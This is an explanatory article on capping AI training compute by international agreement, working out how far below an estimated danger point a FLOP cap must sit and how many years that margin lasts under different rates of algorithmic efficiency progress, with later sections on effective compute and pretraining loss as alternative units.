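# How far below the danger point to set a cap on AI training compute: margins in orders of magnitude and in years

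## Training compute, caps and the danger point

A cap on AI training compute forbids training an AI system with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed such a cap as the core of an international agreement, to prevent anyone from building a system so capable that people could lose control of it or use it to do harm on a very large scale. The cap works only if it is below the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous system. That amount falls over time as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. Whoever sets the cap therefore has to decide how far below that amount to place it, and estimate how long the margin will last.

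### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model's output is noise at first. A training run is the process of adjusting them. The computer feeds a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more text until it has processed trillions of tokens.

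This first and usually longest stage is pretraining. It produces a model that continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Post-training is whatever developers do next to make the model useful. They may train it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Post-training also takes computing power, and developers can apply it to a model that somebody else pretrained years earlier.

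Nearly all the work in both stages consists of additions and multiplications. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of hardware. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of a New York Times article, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. Over 95 days, that is an average of about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole cluster, or roughly 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

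An outsider who knows nothing about the chips can still estimate the compute from the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual rule for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which is four more. Meta's Llama 2, in its largest version, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the rule multiplies two quantities, a developer who enlarges the model and the data in step needs only about 3.2 times as much of each to use ten times the compute.

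The rule gives a decent first estimate for pretraining but leaves out a good deal, including long reinforcement learning runs, failed attempts, experiments, and designs that use only some of their parameters on each token. Figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, cover only a model's final training run.

### Why the proposals limit compute

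Proposals to cap training compute aim to prevent dangerous capabilities. The most direct rule would forbid systems that can do certain dangerous things, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. By the time a test shows that it is dangerous, the developer already has it, and a thief can copy the file. A developer can calculate the compute of a run before it begins, from the planned model size and data or from the number of chips and the days booked on them, and an inspector can check the calculation.

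The tests are also weak. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that a test for dangerous capabilities can only find the dangers its designers thought of. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, adds that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score a lot, and that a high score may be hard to interpret. A model that answers biology exam questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Compute has none of these problems. It is a plain number, and it comes from specialised chips that only a handful of companies make, so governments can track the chips.

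Compute is used as a proxy for capability because the two have risen together. Bhatia illustrates this by giving three generations of OpenAI's models the same opening, "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1, trained with 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, continued with a senseless telephone conversation. GPT-2, trained with about 300 times as much, produced a biography full of errors, including Berlin as his birthplace. GPT-3.5, trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, gave a short and mostly sensible account of Einstein's work. Researchers call the regularity behind this a scaling law, though it is an observed pattern that nobody has derived from deeper principles. Scholefield and colleagues report that critics of compute thresholds cite this limitation and want rules that also use other measures. However, the number of parameters tracks compute and is harder to monitor, and no standard measure exists for the quality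 of training data. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict.

Compute is the preferred measure largely because the alternatives are worse. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an "initial filter" for picking out the runs that deserve attention. If a filter flags a harmless large model, its developer has to do some paperwork, and a later check may still catch a dangerous small model that the filter missed. A cap relies more heavily on compute. It allows every run below the limit, based on compute alone or with whatever monitoring the agreement adds, so the whole scheme fails if a dangerous model needs less compute than the cap.

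### The caps on offer

An early proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), called for a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which it described as about the size of ChatGPT. Other thresholds from those years range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, but many of them trigger oversight rather than a ban. The thresholds in law also place extra duties on developers but allow them to continue training. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26.

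*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the thresholds in recent proposals for international agreements into strict ones, above which training is illegal, and lower ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four proposals give figures. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The loosest are *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 essay by Anthony Aguirre, which he later revised.

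| Proposal | Cap (no training above) | Lower level | Between the lower level and the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |

The figure in the second row is less clearly a strict cap than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling often used in regulatory proposals, at which closer scrutiny would start. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict cap. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, though, so this is presumably what was meant in the first.

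The two proposals at 10^27 FLOP differ more than the table shows, because both also limit the speed of a computing cluster. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, which would allow a run to reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, so the same run would take more than three years. That limit would cap any project that has to finish within a year at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

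Scher and colleagues also propose a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Without such a limit, a developer could keep improving a strong model that predates the agreement while staying far below a cap that applied only to new models.

### The caps beside the largest runs

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models, so the figures for the largest runs are outsiders' estimates. In the newest, Bhatia puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at almost 10^27 FLOP, about fifty million times the figure for GPT-1. Before that, the largest run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of two, which is within the error one should expect of such estimates. There may well have been a larger run that no outsider has been able to estimate.

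The proposed caps would have very different effects. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about the size of the largest run with a public estimate, so it would have allowed nearly everything up to now but would stop the next increase in scale. A cap of 10^25 is below the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. The 10^24 cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs the size of GPT-3.5 and of two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by their figures) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run the size of Llama 2 would be just under that cap.

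Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Not every new model uses more than the last. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training. But the number of models above a given level of compute grows quickly. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. A cap that looks generous when it is signed can constrain dozens of developers a year or two later.

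### Cap, danger point and margin

The danger point is the estimated training compute at which a run using the methods of a stated date would produce an unacceptably dangerous system. The definition needs a date because a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a better model with 2026 methods than with 2023 methods.

The margin is the distance from the cap up to the danger point. Since the quantities involved differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, it is convenient to count that distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

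margin = log10(danger point / cap)

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the danger point, with today's methods, is 10^26 FLOP. The danger point is 100 times the cap, so the margin is two orders of magnitude.

```
10^22     10^23     10^24     10^25     10^26     10^27   FLOP
  |---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
                      |<--- margin: 2 --->|
                     cap            danger point
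```

The margin is measured on a logarithmic scale, so any doubling of the cap, such as from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the danger point falls to the cap, the margin is zero, and a developer can build the dangerous system without breaking the rule. If the danger point falls below the cap, the margin is negative.

The danger point of 10^26 in the example is only an illustration. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they give this as one reason for a low cap. Any error in the estimated danger point changes the margin by the same amount. If the true figure were 10^25, the margin in the example would shrink from two orders of magnitude to one. For the same reason, the caps in the table don't show how cautious the people who proposed them are. Someone who proposes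 10^27 may believe that danger begins at 10^29 and want a margin of two orders of magnitude, while someone who proposes 10^24 may place the danger at 10^25 and accept a margin of one. Calculating a margin requires an estimate of the danger point, perhaps from a treaty's scientific panel, but the method is the same whatever the estimate is.

Even early proposals for such a cap called for adjusting it over time. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work and who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to lower the ceiling over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, but gave no figure or timetable. Later that year, a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil required member states to meet at least once a year to review the threshold.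 The danger point keeps falling between reviews while the cap stays fixed, so the margin has to be large enough to cover that fall.

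## The margin as a stock of time

To know how long a cap will hold, one has to convert its margin from orders of magnitude into years. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. With today's methods, danger begins at a training compute of D.
2. Better methods divide that compute by a factor g every year.
3. The cap stays at C for T years.

After one year the danger point is D / g, after two years it is D / g², and after T years it is D / g^T. The cap rules out dangerous runs for the whole period only if it is no higher than the danger point at the end:

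C ≤ D / g^T

In logarithms, this means that the margin at the start, M = log10(D / C), must be at least T × log10(g). A margin of M orders of magnitude therefore lasts

T = M / log10(g) years

The margin shrinks by the same amount each year, however much is left. At g = 3, that amount is log10(3), or about 0.48 orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is simple, so any doubt about the answer comes from the premises.

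### How firm the premises are

Nobody knows yet what D is. In *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that they may recognise a dangerous threshold only after passing it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Scher and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to recalibrate the threshold over time. Because such tests are imprecise, they want "a substantial safety margin", but they don't say how large. This margin for imprecision has to be added to the T × log10(g) needed to cover progress.

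An error in D amounts to more time when progress is slow. If the true danger point is a tenth of the estimate, the cap fails 2.1 years early at g = 3, but less than seven months early at g = 60. Besides evidence about danger itself, two kinds of technical evidence bear on D: how much post-training adds to a model, and how accurately anyone can count the FLOP in a run. An estimate that ignores post-training puts D too high.

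The second premise has better support, at least in its direction. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), note that a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker model, while one with better algorithms can use less compute without losing capability. They class the latter as natural progress rather than an attempt to evade the rule. If a company reaches a dangerous capability this way, an inspector who checks its FLOP count will find no violation.

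The size of g is much less certain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, and g may also change once a cap is in force. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that help large runs more than small ones. If that is right, a cap that keeps runs small would also slow the fall of the danger point, and the formula with today's g would underestimate how long the margin lasts.

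T depends on institutions, because it is the time for which the parties leave the cap unchanged, either because they haven't noticed the danger point falling or because they can't agree on a lower figure. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and lists better algorithms and new prompting techniques among the causes. If each of the treaty's yearly reviews immediately produced a new cap, T would be one year, and the margin would need to cover only one year of progress. If one review ended without agreement, T would be two years.

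### From orders of magnitude to years

The table converts efficiency rates into time. The figures are pure arithmetic, and they hold whichever rate turns out to be right.

| Efficiency rate (g) | Orders of magnitude used up per year | Years per tenfold | The same in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 9 |
| 60 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 7 |
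| 200 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 5 |

Some researchers instead report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a capability to fall by half. Multiplying the halving time by 3.3 gives the time for a tenfold fall. For example, if the compute needed halves every six months, g is 4 and a margin of one order of magnitude lasts about 20 months.

Disagreements about g matter most at the low end of the table. Each order of magnitude of margin lasts more than a year longer at a rate of 2 than at a rate of 3, but about six weeks longer at 60 than at 200. A treaty body would be in serious trouble at either of the higher rates.

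If the danger point is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and the parties set the cap at 10^25 FLOP, the margin is two orders of magnitude.

| | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point after one year (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Margin after one year | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Danger point after two years (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Margin after two years | 1.0 | 0 | −1.6 |
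| How long the margin lasts | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |

At the slowest of these rates, the parties have about four years before they must lower the cap. At the fastest, the cap is barely adequate at the first yearly review and fails about six weeks later. By the second review, a developer could build the dangerous system with about 1/35 of the permitted compute.

The formula can also give the cap that would be safe for a chosen period. For five years with a danger point of 10^27 FLOP, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at g = 3 and 10^22 at g = 10. At g = 60 it would have to be about 10^18, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-1. No government would agree to a cap that low, and inspectors couldn't enforce it. So when g is high, a large initial margin isn't enough, and the parties would also have to lower the cap quickly or restrict the research that raises g.

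Even when the margin shrinks at a moderate rate, extra time requires a much lower cap. To make a margin of two orders of magnitude last twice as long, it has to be doubled to four, which means lowering the cap a hundredfold.

### What uses up the margin

"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for what lowers the danger point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the improvement comes from better training data rather than new algorithms. The cause makes no difference to the formula, since a developer who needs a tenth of the compute has gained one order of magnitude either way. But it matters for efforts to slow the fall, because a ban on publishing new algorithms would do little to stop a company from quietly improving its data.

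The formula also assumes a smooth decline, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 model design on which today's language models are built, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size removes 0.86 of an order of magnitude from the margin at once. In the worked case, it would shorten the life of the cap from 4.2 years to 2.4 at g = 3, and from 13 months to under 8 at g = 60.

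Subtracting such a jump in every calculation risks counting it twice, because an average rate measured over a period that included one already reflects it. Timing is the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues note that steady progress of threefold a year would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a major innovation might give very little. A remaining margin of 0.8 orders of magnitude lasts 20 months at g = 3, but an innovation as large as the transformer would use it up immediately.

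Delay uses up the margin too. The danger point starts to fall on the date of the estimate, not on the date the treaty takes effect. If L years pass between the two, the condition becomes

C ≤ D / g^(L + T)

After a two-year delay, the cap in the worked case takes effect with 2.2 years left at g = 3 and none at g = 10. At g = 60, it fails more than ten months before it takes effect. Two years would not be slow for an arms control treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited their nuclear weapons, in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994.

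A cap of a given size is more permissive if it is proposed later. In 2023 *Taking control* proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its reasons included GPT-4's high scores in professional exams, predictions by leading researchers and executives that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, and the fact that most AI development used far less compute than that. Scher and colleagues proposed the same cap two years later. If g has been 3 since 2023, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^24 in 2023. By late 2026 it could achieve what would have taken almost 3 × 10^25, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Keeping the 2023 margin would have meant proposing a cap of about 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and would mean proposing about 4 × 10^22 now.

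### What cheaper chips change

Faster or cheaper chips do not use up the margin, because the cap and the danger point are both measured in total operations.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI systems before release, would require certification for models above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It separates the effects of the two trends on that threshold. Better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing brings more firms above it and overwhelms the regulator with applications, which is a reason to raise it. The second reason doesn't apply to a cap that forbids everything above it, since there are no applications to review, but it would still apply to the licensing tiers that several of the proposals place below their caps.

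Cheaper chips make a failed cap more dangerous because more developers can afford a training run of the permitted size. When the margin reaches zero, more developers can therefore build the dangerous system legally.

They also help people who train AI without being monitored. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves a group of chips unmonitored if its total speed is no more than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips for AI data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they would need about a week to carry out 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Because the treaty limits total speed rather than the number of chips, newer chips would not shorten these times for a cluster within the limit. They would still make such a cluster cheaper and, because it would use less electricity, easier to hide.

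Better methods also make these clusters more dangerous, which Barnett treats as a separate problem from the cap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Once the danger point falls that far, lowering the cap achieves little unless inspectors can also find clusters of a dozen chips. In Barnett's limiting case, anyone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

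The margin determines how long a cap stays low enough to be safe if everyone obeys it, but more plentiful chips also leave others less time to respond if someone breaks it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both freeze their capabilities, but the stock of chips doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need 5.7 months, although the gap in capability is the same. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them, because a violator with twice as many chips can finish the same run in half the time.

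### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the most detailed public reasoning for any of the proposed caps. It explains the figures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MIRI describes these figures as its current best guess and expects negotiators to revise them. Some of its reasons describe a margin as the formula defines it, and others express more general caution.

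The delay before an agreement takes effect is the clearest case of a margin being used up. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. At g = 3, the delay uses up 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a later MIRI analysis, gives its author's own expectation for the coming year as about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20, the same delay uses up 1.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues likewise say the 10^24 figure provides "a buffer against algorithmic progress", but neither document gives the buffer's size or how long it should last.

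Once the agreement is in force, MIRI counts on much slower progress, because the treaty would also restrict research. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, which in practice means those that predate the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that it is still gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. It is also gambling that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks, is too little even with whatever methods people develop illegally afterwards. In the formula, the upper threshold's margin must cover the delay, while the lower threshold's margin, which is two orders of magnitude larger, must cover both the delay and the illegal progress.

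MIRI also wants the cap to be well below existing frontier models, and calls this precautionary. The comparison with those models also gives a lower bound on D, because MIRI believes the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The largest known run of 2025, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a run of that size with 2025 methods did not produce a dangerous system, the danger point for those methods was presumably higher. The margin above a cap of 10^24 was then at least log10(500), or 2.7 orders of magnitude. MIRI doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from its belief about those models. The next table shows how much time such a margin would leave if progress continued at the same rate after the agreement took effect.

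| Efficiency rate (g) | Time left if in force after one year | Time left if in force after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 4 weeks |
| 60 | 6 months | None; the cap failed 6 months earlier |

So a cap of 10^24 leaves a comfortable margin if progress is as slow as the older estimate, but a precarious one at the rates MIRI now thinks plausible, unless the research restrictions work. The floor of 2.7 orders of magnitude is also uncertain. The true danger point may be far above the largest run, which would add time. But Grok 4 may not have made the best use of 2025 methods, in which case another developer could have built a more dangerous system with the same compute. MIRI also thinks that frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research. Each larger model that proves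 harmless raises the floor, but this evidence will stop coming once a cap takes effect and prohibits training them.

The right value of g depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing any model more capable than those that already exist. To prevent any more capable model, D is much easier to estimate, because it is the compute that would be needed today to match the best existing model. g is then the rate of catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done falls. MIRI's figure of 20 refers to this rate. To prevent superintelligence, which is MIRI's main aim, g is the rate of progress towards a capability that no model has reached, and there is less reason to think that 20 applies. The last two rows of the table may therefore be too pessimistic about superintelligence,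 but they are still a fair warning for anyone who wants to hold AI at its present level.

The rest of MIRI's case for a low number is general caution. The danger point is unknown, and MIRI explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting method, can't locate it. They predict how well a model will predict text, and nobody has a reliable way to translate that into dangerous abilities. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which are improving fast. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a good reason to set a lower cap than one otherwise would, but it supports 10^23 as well as it supports 10^24. To get a margin from it, MIRI would have to name a pessimistic value of D, such as one it thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, and measure down from there.

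There are reasons not to set the cap even lower. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and a very low cap would give up a great deal of value. Low caps are also harder to police. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and a cluster of 1,000 chips is much less conspicuous than the 100,000 that might carry out a run of 10^26. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice, but only 73 days to reach a cap of 10^23.

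## Effective compute and pretraining loss as units for the margin

A margin in physical FLOP shrinks because the danger point falls while the cap stays fixed. Effective compute and pretraining loss are the two main alternative units in which the danger point, and therefore the margin, might stay constant. Effective compute accounts for the quality of a training run's methods as well as its size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, however the developer trained it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development based partly on loss.

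### What effective compute means

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then both at OpenAI, gave an early definition of effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute it would have taken to reach the level of 2018's AI systems just by enlarging those of 2012. Enlarging could include more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge computer, but nobody can observe that.

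"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares the number of operations needed to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with the number newer designs needed to reach the same accuracy. By 2018 the most efficient design needed 1/25 as many. The compute used in the largest training runs had meanwhile grown by a factor of 300,000. The two gains multiply because researchers had more compute and could do more with each unit of it, so effective compute had grown by a factor of 25 × 300,000, or 7.5 million.

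In general,

effective compute = C × G

where C is the physical compute of the run and G is the efficiency gained since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model today with 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference date. The run counts as 10^26 effective FLOP, because somebody with the older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to get an equally good model. Some AI companies have used this unit to decide when a model is due for new safety tests.

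Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the idea to language models. They treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training data. After t years of progress, a model with N parameters performs like one with N × e^(at) parameters, and D tokens are worth D × e^(bt) tokens. Putting both into the usual rule for training compute gives

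effective compute = 6 × N × e^(at) × D × e^(bt) = C × e^((a+b)t) = C × g^t

so the efficiency rate g is e^(a+b), and G after t years is g^t. Their G includes better data, which they can't separate from better algorithms. It excludes everything developers do after pretraining.

### A cap that lowers itself

Suppose the parties fix the cap at K effective FLOP. A developer may then use K / G physical FLOP. If the danger point was D at the reference date, it is now D / G. Both have fallen by the same factor, so G cancels out:

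margin = log10((D / G) / (K / G)) = log10(D / K)

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the cap is 10^25 and the danger point is 10^27 at the reference date, with g = 3.

| Years since the reference date | G | Cap in physical FLOP | Danger point in physical FLOP | Margin | Margin if the cap had stayed at 10^25 physical FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2 | 2 |
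| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 | 0.1 |

The parties vote once, on K, and after that a technical panel publishes G. Many countries handle pensions similarly, with parliament deciding that pensions will rise with prices and the statistics office publishing the inflation rate. This is attractive for a treaty because a single government that likes the present cap can't block a lower one by refusing to agree to it.

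The treaty would have to say which day's G applies to a run. Over a 100-day training run, the physical cap falls by about a quarter at g = 3 and by two thirds at g = 60, so a run that was legal when it began might be illegal by the time it finished. Using G from the run's starting date would solve this.

A bigger difficulty is that the cap can fall faster than inspectors can improve. At g = 3, the cap in the table falls to 5 × 10^23 FLOP in only 2.7 years, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can do that much computation in a year.

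Indexing also doesn't remove the need for a margin, which has to cover the panel's delays and its mistakes. If the panel takes a year to measure G, the cap is always a year out of date, which uses up 0.5 orders of magnitude of the margin at g = 3 and 1.8 at g = 60. That loss doesn't grow from year to year unless progress speeds up, but the loss from underestimating g does. If the panel thinks g is 3 when it is really 10, the margin shrinks by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. A margin of two orders of magnitude then lasts 3.8 years, which is still longer than the two years it would last if nobody adjusted the cap.

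### Measuring the efficiency gain

The panel would have to make choices that change the answer. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet for 90 passes through its data, although it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had counted only those 62, they would have estimated a 30-fold gain by 2019 instead of a 44-fold one. They also changed the schedule for adjusting the newer networks' parameters during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

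Statistical estimates have the same problem. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 for the transformer's efficiency gain has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That interval spans 1.1 orders of magnitude, more than half of a margin of two, even though the transformer is one of the most closely studied innovations in the field.

G also depends on the task. In Hernandez and Brown's data, efficiency doubled every 16 months for recognising images but every 6 months for translation, where the compute needed fell by a factor of 61 in three years. A treaty panel would instead want the figure for designing weapons, breaking into computers or doing AI research. It would have to choose which abilities to measure, and an average across them would understate progress in whichever was improving fastest. A cautious panel would therefore use the rate for the fastest-improving ability it could measure.

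Companies also differ in how efficiently they train models, and they keep their best methods secret. If the panel bases G on published methods and one company's methods are three times as efficient, that company can legally train a model with three times the intended effective compute. Its margin is then smaller by about half an order of magnitude. Applying the best company's G to everyone would be safe, but it would limit the others to weaker models than the cap was meant to allow. A separate G for each company would be fairer, but the company with the best methods would get the lowest limit on physical compute, so every company would have a reason to hide its discoveries.

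The definition assumes that a better method is better by the same factor at every amount of compute. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, G moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. Real methods don't always behave this way. Ho and colleagues note that some older designs can be more efficient than the transformer in small models, and that recent innovations may do little for models far smaller than today's. They also tried versions of their statistical model in which progress changes the slope of the curve. These predicted the data almost as well as the version they preferred, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. If the slope changes, a G measured on small runs is wrong for large ones.

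Compounding the gains over many years adds to the uncertainty. Extrapolating the average rate found by Ho and colleagues gives a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They warn that their results don't show that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a very large older one.

The definition is weakest for abilities that no AI system has had before. Hernandez and Brown suggest that enlarging DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For some abilities, they say, the old methods would need an astronomical amount, and the ratio might then not mean much. A dangerous capability that nobody has yet built may well be one of these. The panel could measure G for abilities that models already have, but would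 have to hope that the figure also applied to the new one.

### What a tenfold gain means in capability

An order of magnitude of effective compute doesn't give a diplomat much sense of how close a permitted model is to a dangerous one. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that, for AI systems that already match top human professionals, a tenfold gain would allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and each about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. On a simpler version of the scale, each copy would rise 20-fold in the ranking of human professionals, so a system equal to the 1,000th-best software engineer would become equal to the 50th-best.

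The figure of 1.2 rests on rough comparisons. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, were also about one standard deviation apart in programming and mathematics contests. Other evidence points to larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests two to four. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative.

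Suppose a treaty's scientific panel concludes that danger begins three standard deviations above the best existing model. If each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, the danger point is 2.5 orders of magnitude above that model. If each adds six, it is half an order of magnitude above. Effective compute can keep a margin constant once somebody has located the danger point, but it is a poor way to locate that point from a description of what the dangerous system could do.

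### How loss is related to compute

Pretraining loss would let the parties skip the estimate of G. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a large body of text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

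Ho and colleagues use a standard scaling law for loss:

L = L0 + A / N^α + B / D^β

L0 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, the third as the training data grow, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If a developer always enlarges the model and the data in the best proportion, the law simplifies to

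L = L0 + k / C^γ

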